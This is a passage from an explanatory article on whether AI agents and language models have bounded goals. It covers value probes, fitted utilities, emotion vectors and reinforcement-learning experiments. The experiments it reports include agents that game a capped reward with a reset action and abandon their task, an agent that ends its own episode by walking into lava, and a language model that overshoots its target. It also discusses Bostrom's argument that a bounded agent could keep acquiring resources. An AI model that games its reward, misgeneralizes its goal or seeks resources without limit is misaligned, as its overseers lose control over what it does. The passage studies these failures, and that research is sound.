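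Researchers can also test how much the extra states matter by training one group of agents with surplus states and another without, then giving both groups a surplus. If the groups behave alike, the extra training probably didn't change the goal, and the critic trained with surplus states can reasonably stand in for the other. Monster Gridworld comes close to such a test. Once the monsters were gone, the agents that had trained for 100 steps stopped seeking shields, but those that had trained for 25 kept seeking them, so a critic from the first group would have been a poor guide to the second.

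## Do language models hold value estimates that level off?

Language models contain at least three kinds of value-like signal that can look flat as an amount grows, but so far none of this flattening is good evidence of a bounded goal. A model's estimate of its chance of success has to level off, because no chance exceeds 100%. Its preferences between amounts of a good roughly follow a logarithm, which rises without limit. Its ratings of how good an amount would feel can be almost flat when it rates one amount at a time, but they are nearly proportional to the amount when it rates several together.

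A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A finished model has no critic, even if its training used one, so researchers look for value estimates by training probes on the hidden states. A linear probe multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight and adds up the results, which measures how far the hidden state lies along one direction. If the sum tracks expected reward or preference, that direction is a value direction.

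### The chance of success

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for an estimate of success in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*. They treat an unfinished answer as a state and each new token as an action. The only reward comes at the end, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The value of a state is therefore the model's chance of going on to answer correctly, as it is for the critics described in *TPPO*.

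The probe is a two-layer network that reads the hidden state from one layer of the model. Temporal-difference learning trains it by adjusting each prediction towards the next one, and the last prediction towards the actual reward. Without discounting, a probe that outputs 0.6 after one token and 0.7 after the next has an error of 0.1 at that step. A probe that learned only from the final reward could rely on fixed features of the question instead of tracking how the answer was going.

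Xu and colleagues call each number in the hidden state a neuron. They removed the neurons that the probe weighted least and tested how well the rest predicted success before the model began its answer. These early predictions were only moderately accurate, but they were about as accurate with under 1% of the neurons as with all of them. The researchers call the remaining neurons value neurons.

To see whether the model uses these neurons, they set the top 1% to zero in one layer at a time and gave the model MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. They compared this with removing equally many neurons chosen in other ways:

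| Neurons set to zero | Average accuracy | Range over four layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | – |
| Value neurons | 20.3% | 1.2–37.0% |
| Random neurons | 74.6% | 73.4–77.0% |
| Neurons from a probe for the next token | 76.4% | 75.2–77.4% |
| Neurons with the largest weights | 71.6% | 61.6–75.4% |
| Neurons picked by Wanda, a pruning method | 65.8% | 48.2–74.8% |

Removing value neurons from one layer also cut accuracy on school mathematics from 93.0% to 52.8%, while accuracy on two tests of factual recall changed by less than four percentage points. This is consistent with the neurons helping to track reward. However, general damage to the network could also harm long chains of reasoning more than the recall of a single fact.

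Xu and colleagues describe the evidence from these interventions as preliminary. A probe trained on a different set of answers might pick out different neurons. Some of the chosen neurons may also have unusually large activations, and removing such neurons could disrupt the model whatever they encode.

In the same study, the researchers identified "dopamine neurons", which track changes in the chance of success. They split answers into paragraphs and had the model complete each answer several times from every paragraph break. They used the share of correct completions as the value at that break, and trained a second probe to predict how much the value changed from one break to the next. In their examples, a dopamine neuron's activation peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a logical error. The largest possible increase shrinks as success becomes more certain, so if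 the chance of success is already 0.98, the next paragraph can raise it by at most 0.02.

An accurate estimate of success levels off for the same reason as a Go program's estimate of winning. Suppose a user asks for five synonyms, the grader accepts any answer with at least five correct ones, and each synonym the model writes has an independent 80% chance of being correct:

| Synonyms written | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
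|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 33% | 66% | 85% | 94% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The plateau starts at around ten synonyms, although the target is five. It would start in the same place if the user had asked for as many synonyms as possible but the grader still gave a score of 1 for five or more and 0 for fewer.

The researchers also choose which reward the probe learns to predict. Someone could train another probe on the same hidden states to predict how many synonyms the model will write, and that estimate might keep rising. Neither curve would show which quantity the model's behaviour serves.

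Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) reported a direction that is less tied to one grader. According to *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), they trained a small language model to move through a maze by text, rewarding it for reaching one kind of tile and penalizing it for reaching another. The model's average activations on paths that ended on each kind of tile lay in nearly opposite directions. The resulting axis also distinguished right from wrong answers to unrelated mathematics questions. Adding the "penalty" direction to the model's activations made it express doubt, restart its work, refuse more requests and report less confidence in its answers. These effects also appeared in models without the maze training, which suggests that the axis already existed.

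Han and colleagues interpret the axis as an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals. They compared a good tile with a bad one, which doesn't show how the signal would change with two, five or fifty good tiles. Even a plateau would be ambiguous, because a signal that measures progress against the model's own expectations could level off even if the goal were open-ended, as happens with KataGo's moving centre.

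### Preferences between outcomes

Preferences are a better place to look for an open-ended goal because they don't need an upper limit. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured them by giving language models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or seeing global poverty fall by 10%, and asking which they would prefer. The study covered 500 outcomes and 23 models. The researchers collected 20 answers for each pair they used, ten in each order, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

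From these choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher for outcomes the model prefers. They used a Thurstonian model, which treats each utility as varying randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of choices between pairs that played no part in the fitting. Utilities fitted to random answers predicted 50.3%.

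Mazeika and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict these utilities from a model's hidden states as it reads an outcome. The probes did little better than chance on a model with one billion parameters, but on larger models they were nearly as accurate as the utilities themselves. The hidden states of large models therefore contain a candidate value direction for preferences.

This doesn't show that the model uses the direction to choose. Williams describes a later experiment by Gilg and colleagues that tested this for choices between tasks. Adding a similar preference direction to the activations of Gemma-3-27B could make it choose a task it would otherwise have rejected. Removing the direction barely changed its ordinary choices, so the direction is at most part of the mechanism. Adding the direction had no effect in a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B.

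To study amounts, Mazeika and colleagues used outcomes of the form "N units of X", where X might be human lives in a particular country or years of good health for a particular person. For each good they fitted a logarithm:

$$U(N) = a\ln N + b$$

They report that this often fits very well. With a = 1, b = 0 and both variances again at 0.5, the formulas give:

| Amount N | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
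| Utility | 0 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Gain from one more unit | 0.69 | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Predicted chance of choosing N + 1 over N | 76% | 53.8% | 50.4% | 50.04% |

These returns diminish without reaching a plateau, since each tenfold increase adds another 2.3 to the value estimate. But 20 answers per pair are too few to distinguish a 50.4% preference from indifference, so the curve looks flat from about 100 units when the amounts compared are close together.

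A direct choice between 100 units and 101 would be a sharper test. The Thurstonian model treats the random variation in the two utilities as independent, but these options differ only in quantity, so a language model that prefers more would probably choose 101 nearly every time. A model with a threshold goal of 100 should have no consistent preference. This comparison plays the same role as the action gap.

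The logarithm's close fit doesn't rule out a plateau either. Mazeika and colleagues left a good out of their comparisons when the logarithm's average squared error exceeded 0.05. Suppose a model's utility for a good rises by 0.5 with each tenfold increase up to 100 units and then stays flat. For the amounts 1, 3, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000, a logarithm would explain 91% of the variation, with an average squared error of only about 0.013. The good would stay in the comparisons even though its utility had stopped rising. Testing whether any real curves level off would require comparing how well the logarithm and the levelling curve fit new amounts.

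The researchers weren't testing for bounded goals, and they used goods that people usually want more of. A model's preference for saving 1,000 lives over saving 100 is weak evidence about whether it would stop at five paperclips when asked for five.

Some amounts also matter only as a means to something else. In another test, Mazeika and colleagues described 20 situations in which each of two starting states could lead to a good or a bad ending with different probabilities. Larger models' utilities for all the states more closely matched a value function based on a reward for the endings. The fit was poor when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. A utility curve for money may therefore flatten because of what the model expects money to achieve, even if the model values the final result without limit.

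### Preferences that change with the task

A fitted utility curve also depends on what the model is doing when it makes the choices. Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities stayed similar when they translated the questions, changed the punctuation or relabelled the options. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) instead had the model choose between two outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. It could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before answering.

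One study tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 50 outcomes. The broad order of preferences across categories stayed mostly the same when the task changed, but the order within a category often shifted. Exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region a model treats as equal to one life in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. With no task, the models gave another set of preferences rather than an average of those they gave with tasks.

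This would move a plateau if it changed a, but not if it changed only b, which raises or lowers the curve without bending it. Either change can alter the exchange rate between two goods, which depends on the difference in b divided by a when both goods have the same a. Suppose an observer calls a curve flat once another unit adds less than 0.01. That happens at about 100 units with a = 1 and at about 50 with a = 0.5. If writing a news article instead of a Reddit post halved a, the apparent plateau would also halve, even though the model had no target in either context. A plateau that stayed at the same amount in every context would be more convincing evidence of a bounded goal.

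### Ratings of how an outcome would feel

Ratings of feeling flatten much more than fitted utilities do, at least under some conditions. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked ten models how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12 in a gamble. Ratings ran from −50 for very unhappy to +50 for very happy. They fitted power laws of the form

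$$\text{rating} = \beta x^{\rho}$$

where x is the amount, β sets the overall strength of the ratings and ρ determines how they grow. If ρ is 1, doubling the amount doubles the rating. If ρ is 0, every win gets the same rating.

When each prompt contained only one amount, the nine models with post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, had exponents between 0.01 and 0.37. The tenth model, which had no post-training, had an exponent of about 0.07, so post-training is probably not the only cause of the flattening. With an exponent of 0.01, a win of £12 gets a rating only 4% higher than a win of £0.20, which is one-sixtieth the size. Someone who read these ratings as a value curve would conclude that the first 20 pence satisfied the model.

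The researchers then changed how two of the models, gpt-5-nano and kimi-k2.5, saw the amounts. They also repeated the experiment with percentage gains and losses on a stock:

| How the model rated the amounts | Exponent for gambles | Rating for £12 divided by rating for £0.20 | Exponent for stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | about 0.16–0.20 | 1.9–2.3 | 0.26–0.43 |
| One at a time, with its earlier ratings in view | 0.34–0.56 | 4.0–9.9 | 0.52–0.68 |
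| All in one prompt | 0.87–0.98 | 35–55 | 0.98–0.99 |

The same models gave a nearly flat curve or a nearly straight line, depending on what else was in the prompt. The middle row averages very different runs, some close to a straight line and others close to a step. Marks and Vollberg suggest that a model can calibrate its ratings once it has others to compare them with. If the prompt contains only "£2", nothing in it indicates whether the next question will be about £12 or £12,000, but a model given the whole list can spread its answers over the scale.

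The limited scale also contributes to the flattening. When Gemini 3 Flash rated amounts one at a time, it gave gains of £2 or less an average rating of about 38 and gains of £6 or more an average of about 50, the highest rating available. It could not have rated larger gains higher.

The models' choices were much more sensitive to amounts than their isolated ratings were. With an exponent of 0.2, the rating for £12 is only 1.43 times the rating for £2, so an even chance of £12 or nothing is worth 0.72 times as much as a certain £2. A model that chose by these ratings would take the £2. But when a gamble had the higher average payoff, five of the models, including gpt-5-nano and kimi-k2.5, took it on at least 94% of trials. The ratings didn't reliably explain choices better than the amounts of money did. A flat rating is therefore poor evidence that a model is indifferent to larger amounts.

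### Emotion vectors and a changing dose

Ratings are only text, but *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) measured how Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations respond to a changing number. For each of 171 emotions, the researchers had the model write stories about characters who felt it, and averaged the model's activations over those stories. They then subtracted the average over all the emotions to get a direction for each one, which they call an emotion vector.

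They then used prompts in which a user reports taking X mg of Tylenol, a painkiller, for back pain. They varied only X, from safe to dangerous doses, and measured the emotion vectors just before the model's reply. According to Williams, the activations shifted along an axis that matches human judgements of how pleasant or unpleasant emotions are. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, reports a similar effect of numbers in a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B.

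This is close to a quantity sweep, and the quantity is one people can have too much of. But the prompt gives the model no target to reach, and the danger is to the user. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same vectors represent the emotions of the assistant, the user and characters in stories. A shift at a dangerous dose may therefore represent the user's situation, or the tone of a suitable reply, even if none of the model's goals has changed.

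Emotion vectors influence preferences. The researchers had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and scored each activity with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. An experimenter could use the same method to test whether an emotion vector affects the choice to take one more unit.

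### Wellbeing scores

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) extends the method of *Utility Engineering* from outcomes to conversations. Researchers showed a model two transcripts written as if it had taken part in them, and asked which experience had made it "more happy / less sad". They fitted utilities to the answers and estimated a zero point that separates good experiences from bad ones. They also asked models to rate single conversations from 1 to 7. Williams reports that linear probes in 12 models predicted 82.9% of the choices between conversations, almost as many as the fitted utilities (84.6%).

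The Center for AI Safety's published scores compare kinds of experience, with positive personal reflection at +2.30, coding at +0.70, tedious tasks at −0.33 and attempts to bypass a model's safety training at −1.63. They don't show whether a fifth hour of coding would add as much as the first. According to Williams, the researchers also compared bundles of experiences, and the results suggest that the sizes of the differences in utility are meaningful, as well as the order. Comparing bundles with one, two, five and ten copies of the same experience would be a natural way to look for a plateau.

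Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, argues that this evidence doesn't distinguish pleasure or displeasure from preferences, judgements of value or role-play. A model could report that a conversation made it happy because it judged the conversation to be worthwhile, or because a happy answer suited its character. This ambiguity also matters when amounts increase, because an animal's pleasure in food usually fades as it eats, but a model's judgement that ten good conversations are better than five needn't change as it has more of them.

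In the most relevant behavioural test, models could call a function to end a conversation. They did so more often in conversations with low wellbeing scores, though the relationship was much weaker in some models than in others. Williams points out that judging a topic to be inappropriate could cause a model both to end the conversation and to report being sad. He adds that the researchers didn't alter activations along the direction their probe had found, and that they tested whether models end bad experiences but not whether they seek more of good ones. To look for satiety, researchers would need to run that second test, repeatedly offering a model something it had scored highly and recording whether it accepted less often after each round.

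### An experiment with three instructions

None of the experiments above sets a target in the prompt and then varies an amount from below that target to above it. A simple text game could do this. In each prompt, the model would be instructed to collect exactly 5 coins, at least 5 coins, or as many coins as possible. The prompt would also include the number of coins the model holds, n, which would vary from 0 to 20 while the rest of the text stayed the same.

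The experimenter would take value directions from earlier work on other tasks, such as predicting success at mathematics or preferences between outcomes, and fix them before the game begins, because a probe trained on the game could learn to compare n with 5 even if the model made no such evaluation. The experimenter would measure activations just before the model's reply in two versions of the prompt, one where the game has just ended and one where the model must choose whether to take another coin or stop.

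| Instruction | Value when the game ends with n coins | Choice while the game continues |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 5 | Highest at 5 | Takes a coin below 5, stops at 5 or more |
| At least 5 | Reaches its maximum at 5, then stays flat | Takes a coin below 5, either choice from 5 |
| As many as possible | Keeps rising | Takes a coin at every n |

The finished-game version is necessary because a model with three coins and plenty of time left can still succeed. While the game continues, the model's estimated chance of success might be close to 1 at every amount up to five. The "at least 5" curve could then be flat everywhere, and the "exactly 5" curve could be flat until it drops at six.

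The results in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* are a reason to run the sweep both with one amount per prompt and with earlier amounts visible. The sweep should also cover several tasks or settings, since preferences can change between them.

### Number size and the wording of the instruction

A direction might respond to large numbers whatever they mean. To correct for this, the experimenter can run the same sweep with a prompt in which the coins are irrelevant, for example one that mentions n coins on a table and asks for a translation. Subtracting this baseline leaves the effect of the instruction:

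$$\text{effect}(n) = v(n,\ \text{instruction}) - v(n,\ \text{coins irrelevant})$$

Suppose the baseline rises by 0.1 per coin because of number size alone. Under "at least 5", the raw signal rises by 0.3 per coin up to five coins and by 0.1 per coin after that, so it never levels off. Subtracting the baseline gives a corrected signal that rises by 0.2 per coin up to five coins and is flat after that.

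Subtraction works only if the two effects simply add up, so other checks are useful:

- Change the target to 8, 12 or 17. A plateau that comes from the target should move with it.
- Ask for as few coins as possible. The value should now fall as n grows, while a response to number size would still rise.
- Replace the coins with flour, and give the same amount as 5 kg or 5,000 g. If the signal follows the amount, the two versions should give the same result.

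The possibility that the model merely represents the instruction is harder to rule out. To understand "collect exactly 5", the model has to represent the number 5, and it may also detect when the number of coins matches. This could produce a peak at five without affecting the model's choices. One control tells the model that the limit of 5 no longer applies and that it should now collect as many coins as possible. If the peak remains, it isn't tracking the model's current task. Another control gives the target to someone else and has the model only report on that person's progress. A peak there would suggest a general representation of whether anyone has met a target, much like emotion vectors that apply to any speaker.

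Altering the activations would test whether the signal affects behaviour. The experimenter could add a preference direction while the model reads the option to take another coin, and see whether the model takes a sixth coin more often under "exactly 5". Adding a random direction of the same size would show how much of the change comes from disturbing the network. Removing the preference direction would test whether the model's ordinary choices depend on it.

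The experimenter knows the instruction in every prompt, so comparing how often a plateau appears under "at least 5" and under "as many as possible" would also measure how strongly a plateau supports the conclusion that the goal is bounded. The experimenter should separately report prompts where the model's choices go against the instruction, because a model can describe a target correctly and still overshoot it.

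An instruction gives a model a goal for one conversation, but the original question is about goals acquired in training. A second experiment could train two copies of the same model on the coin game using the same prompt, which would mention no target. One copy would earn a point for each coin up to five, and the other would earn a point for every coin. Both would need practice with more than five coins. If the value signal then levelled off at five only in the first copy, the plateau could not come from a number in the prompt.

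## Does an agent stop seeking more once its value estimate levels off?

An agent does not reliably stop seeking more once its value estimate levels off. One agent walked past the point that its critic rated highest. Other agents could easily collect nearly all of a capped reward, but most of them never learned the task they were meant to do next. A third kind of agent expected almost no further reward and ended its own episode. None of these experiments increased a quantity until the value estimate levelled off and then tested whether the agent stopped there. They show ways in which behaviour can fail to follow from a value estimate, but they don't measure how often this happens.

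### The actor and the critic in CoinRun

The clearest mismatch comes from the CoinRun experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the episode.

The researchers took 950 images from different stages of the levels and compared the critic's output with and without a coin in view. The output was much higher at the ends of levels than elsewhere, and the coin made no detectable difference. They then let the agent walk through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time, past the states its critic rated highest.

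In training, nothing lay beyond the wall, so no experience there could correct either network. "Move right" was a good enough rule for the actor in every training level. The critic had to predict how soon the reward would come, and the wall was a good cue for that. The paper attributes the mismatch to different inductive biases, meaning that the two networks tend to learn different patterns even when several fit the data equally well.

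The way a critic trains an actor also leaves room for them to differ. In the simplest actor-critic methods, the critic's estimate only serves as a baseline, which the training code subtracts from the return that followed each action. Suppose that taking a unit leads to a return of 1, waiting leads to 0, and the actor currently does each half the time. If the critic correctly outputs 0.5, the two actions score 0.5 and −0.5. If it wrongly outputs 100, they score −99 and −100. The average update depends only on the difference between the scores, which is 1 in both cases, so the actor still learns to take the unit, though much less steadily. An actor could therefore learn to stop at five units even if its critic's curve had no plateau. (PPO usually mixes the critic's estimates for later states into the return, so some errors do affect the actor.)

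Many language models learn without a critic. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, their average of 0.5 replaces the critic's estimate. A value direction in such a model may still influence what the model does, but we can't infer this from its role in training, because training didn't use it.

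The CoinRun mismatch matters less for programs that choose actions directly from the critic's value estimates. If the designers had discarded the actor and made the agent move to whichever nearby state had the highest value, it would have stopped at the wall. Many Go programs work roughly like this, which is why their choice of move doesn't depend on the winning margin once their value estimates saturate.

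### A capped reward and a reset action

Metoyer tested whether a bounded reward keeps an agent on task when it can easily satisfy its own needs. In the main task, DoorKey, an agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent earns up to 1 point for reaching the goal, and less the longer it takes.

The agent also has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows at every step, up to a maximum of 1. The drive is the sum of the squared needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The agent's reward is the amount by which the drive falls. As with other drive-reduction rewards, the total reward can't exceed the starting drive.

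Some agents had an extra action that resets all three needs to zero. Taking it on the first step immediately earns 0.75, the most reward the needs can ever provide. After that, nearly all the remaining reward is at the goal, so a sensible agent would go there.

Metoyer used PPO to train 80 agents with the reset action and 80 without it, and counted a run as solved if the agent reached the goal in at least 90% of episodes late in training. Only 2 of the 80 runs with the reset action were solved, compared with 71 of the 80 without it. In a second task, none of the 20 runs with the reset action were solved, compared with all 20 without it.

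The reward rule didn't favour this behaviour. Metoyer generated 200 DoorKey maps and calculated the discounted return an agent could earn by resetting once or twice and also reaching the goal. The best such route earned at least 1.46 on every map, while the trained agents typically got about 0.7.

The agents' choices were close to random, and they didn't settle into repeating the reset action either. Entropy, a measure of how evenly an agent spreads its choices, can't exceed 1.946 with seven actions, and the median for late training was between 1.84 and 1.94 in all four settings. Depending on the setting, the agents pressed the reset action on 6% to 27% of steps, compared with the 14% that choosing evenly would give. They usually got the key (in 73–92% of episodes) but rarely opened the door (14–17%).

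Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. Random presses already keep the needs low, so an agent can collect most of the capped reward without learning anything. A near-random agent also constantly receives small rewards from pressing but rarely reaches the goal, so those rewards may interfere with what it could learn from reaching it. The training logs fit this explanation. Nearly all the agents reached the goal early in training, but of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had partly learned to reach it before their success declined.

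Charging the agent for each press made a large difference. The table shows the results for one of the settings, with 20 runs at each cost:

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Steps spent pressing (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 0.0% |

Metoyer predicted that a penalty of 0.1 would be too low to restore the task. The agents learned more slowly with that penalty than without a reset action, but every run succeeded.

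A capped reward can also lead to repetition when there is no reset action. When the needs grew by 1/30 per step, 18 of 20 DoorKey runs ended with the agent repeatedly picking up and dropping the key or opening and closing the door. In replays of agents whose needs grew even faster, the agents averaged 137 to 184 pickup attempts per episode. This kept one need low while the other two stayed near their maximum, and the total reward from the needs was negative. An observer would be unlikely to guess that such an agent's reward had a cap. The repetition did not persist in the second task, and it disappeared from DoorKey when Metoyer turned off a common step that rescales the training signal in each batch.

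In Metoyer's runs with a reset action, the needs stayed close to zero and the agents earned almost no reward from the goal. Metoyer did not examine the critics, but an accurate one would therefore have given values near zero for most of each episode. An observer might take those flat values as a sign that the agent had enough, although it kept acting almost at random for more than 600 steps.

These learning failures show that capping a reward doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn when to stop and move on. They occurred in two small tasks with one training method, and a well-trained agent with a bounded goal might behave differently.

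### Ending the episode instead of resting

The Crafter agent learned its game well, and its critic's estimates fall close to zero once it has earned most of the available points. Naderi and colleagues found that it then often walks into lava, which ended 69.0% of their 10,000 recorded episodes. The share was 78.0% when the agent had mined a diamond and 64.2% when it hadn't, so the behaviour was common even when the agent could still earn a point.

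The reward rule explains why. An agent that dies of hunger or thirst loses 0.1 reward for each health point, or 0.9 from full health before discounting. Stepping into lava ends the episode at once with no penalty. Just before the agent stepped into lava, its food, water or energy was at 2 or below in 99.2% of cases, so it would soon lose health unless it acted. Its health was still full in 57.2% of cases, and the critic's estimate was negative in 71.8%. The last figure is hard to interpret without a comparison, since the estimates are near zero for much of an episode.

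Changing the reward gives better evidence. Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for any death, including death by lava. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 2 that arrives 100 steps later counts as only 0.73, so the agent gains by putting death off. The new agent no longer walked into lava, and it mined diamonds and ate plants more often. The researchers trained only one agent under each rule, but the behavior changed in the direction expected from the rewards.

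A low, flat value estimate can therefore precede drastic action. An agent's behaviour depends on how its options compare, and ending the episode can be one of them. Suppose the agent in the toy world with a target of 5 can also leave, which ends the episode and earns nothing. With the distance penalty, an agent with no units expects −9.05 if it stays and 0 if it leaves, so it leaves without collecting anything. With the drive-reduction reward, it expects 4.10 if it stays, so it collects its five units. The two rules led to the same behaviour before only because the agent could not leave.

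The same thing can happen when two rewards differ by a constant. Adding 0.01 to the reward at every step makes no difference to an agent that can't end its episode, but if the agent can end it and has a discount factor of 0.99, staying becomes worth up to 1 point more. Before predicting that an agent will rest on a plateau, an observer should check whether the agent can end the episode and what it would earn by doing so.

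### Language models that overshoot a target

In BioBlue, the tests by Pihlakas and Kuriakose, language models sometimes drifted past their targets, mainly when they had to regulate two quantities at once. When there was only one quantity, both tested models mostly kept it near its target and could wait when it was too high.

In one run with two quantities, GPT-4o mini did well at first, but from about step 42 it kept adding to one quantity that was already above its target. By the last step, that quantity was 227 units too high.

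In another run, the model went much further. From step 31 it added 15 units, then 20, 25, 30 and 35 on successive steps, and it kept increasing the amount with a few interruptions. At step 99 it added 325 units, which left the quantity 10,984 units above its target. The scoring rule gave that step 325 points for consumption and deducted 109,840 for excess. The other quantity stayed within a few units of its target for almost the whole run.

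The steady increases of five look like a number sequence that the model was continuing. The possible causes Pihlakas and Kuriakose list include the model copying its own recent actions and a default tendency to maximise. If the model was copying, an internal value signal might have correctly fallen as the excess grew without affecting what the model did, but if the model had come to treat more as better, the signal might have kept rising. The study did not measure any internal signal, so it can't distinguish these possibilities.

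### Preferences that don't work as incentives

A model's stated preferences may also have little effect on how hard it works. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven language models. As in *Utility Engineering*, they fitted utilities to each model's choices between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting.

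Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations. In the prompt, a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won a competition. For each task, the researchers compared a prompt offering an outcome the model had ranked high with an otherwise identical prompt offering one it had ranked low. Three language models then judged which piece of writing was better, without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

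If the utilities worked as incentives, the models should have written better for outcomes they preferred. Across 8,400 pairs of prompts, they didn't. Other changes to the prompt did affect quality:

| First prompt compared with second | Wins for the first | Clear improvements, out of 28 pairings of model and task |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| Instruction to make a special effort, no such instruction | 76.8% | 25 |
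| "World-class" writer, "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |
| Harmful cause, no cause | 40.5% | – |

The effort instruction shows that the models could write better and that the judges could tell. The harmful cause lowered quality, so the models did not ignore what the sponsor would fund. Larger differences in utility had no more effect than small ones, and letting the models reason before writing didn't help. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better essays than a competition with nothing at stake.

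So for these tasks, a model whose utility keeps rising with the number of lives won't necessarily work harder to save more of them. By the same reasoning, a utility that levels off wouldn't show that the model's effort will drop.

But deciding whether to take another unit is a choice between two options, which is closer to the questions used to fit the utilities than to writing an essay. Fitted utilities might predict that choice well but poorly predict what the model does in a long task where nobody asks it whether to continue. Zhou and Ackerman also cite work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched some of their behaviour, including the advice they gave about donations, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

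### Seeking certainty about a bounded goal

Even an agent that has learned its bounded goal perfectly and acts on it could, in theory, keep seeking resources. In a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep checking that they are all there and up to standard, and acquire more resources for further checks. Each check brings less benefit than the last, but the agent has no reason to stop unless another action has a higher expected utility.

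Suppose that the agent is 99% sure it has succeeded, and that each check finds and fixes 90% of whatever faults remain:

| Checks so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the goal is met | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% | 99.999% | 99.9999% |
| Gain from one more check | 0.009 | 0.0009 | 0.00009 | 0.000009 | 0.0000009 |

Almost any observer would call the value estimate flat by the third check, but the action gap for another check is still positive, so a perfect maximiser would keep checking for ever. An observer who has correctly found a plateau in the number of paperclips could therefore still be wrong to expect the agent to stop acquiring resources.

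One reply is that the effort of checking can outweigh the gain. If the effort of each check reduces the value the agent gets by 0.00001, the agent makes three checks and then stops, because a fourth would add only 0.000009. Bostrom's example applies only if checking has no relevant downside. He also argues that a very capable agent could acquire resources with less and less effort, so the effort required may not restrain it for long. Harm to other people restrains it only if its goal counts that harm. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's later book, mentions other things that would weaken the incentive, including short time horizons and an aversion to risk.

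A deadline can also encourage restraint. If the goal is to have 32 paperclips at noon, nothing the agent does in the afternoon can change whether it succeeded. A daily goal gives a different reason for restraint, because seizing resources to recheck today's paperclips could provoke resistance that threatens tomorrow's.

Designers could also build in a tolerance. BioBlue's scoring does this for quantities, with no penalty for being within 10 units of the target. The agent still has an incentive to become more certain that the quantity is within that range, so the tolerance has to cover probability as well. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set level. If each paperclip is worth 1 and the level is 9, the agent can stop when it is 90% sure of having made ten, without recounting them. But one of the plans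 it accepts may be to turn itself into a maximiser.

Aspiration-based designs go further by replacing maximisation with the aim of hitting a chosen expected value. If the aim is 5 apples on average, and one plan yields 3 and another yields 6, the agent follows the second plan with probability 2/3, since 3 × 1/3 + 6 × 2/3 = 5. Over many steps, it adjusts the aim after each result. The agent hits the original aim exactly if its model of the world is right and the aim lies between the lowest and highest averages it can achieve. An agent that aims for a 99% chance of having 32 paperclips would have no reason to raise that chance to 99.9999%.

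Aiming for a moderate average doesn't by itself make such an agent safe. It could achieve a moderate average temperature by gambling between an ice age and extreme heat, so designers need further rules for choosing among the plans that meet the aim. The agent may also stop without a plateau in its estimates. Its estimate of how many apples it could get might keep rising with its resources, even though its decision rule is to stop at five.

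Bostrom's argument assumes an agent that can act on differences as small as one in a million, but today's networks are much less precise. Like a Go program with a safe lead, a trained agent on a plateau may choose almost arbitrarily, or out of habit, between checking, waiting and doing something else. The objection is therefore more serious for very capable agents than for the ones in these experiments.

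### Tests that would link a plateau to behaviour

To find out whether a plateau is related to stopping, an experimenter can change the amount that the agent perceives. Suppose the toy world's agent stops at five units, and the experimenter alters its input to always show two units fewer than it holds. If the agent stops because of the amount, it should now stop at seven real units, and the plateau in its critic's estimates should also move to seven. If it has only learned to wait after the fifth step, it will still stop at five. Repeating the test with other offsets would make a coincidence unlikely.

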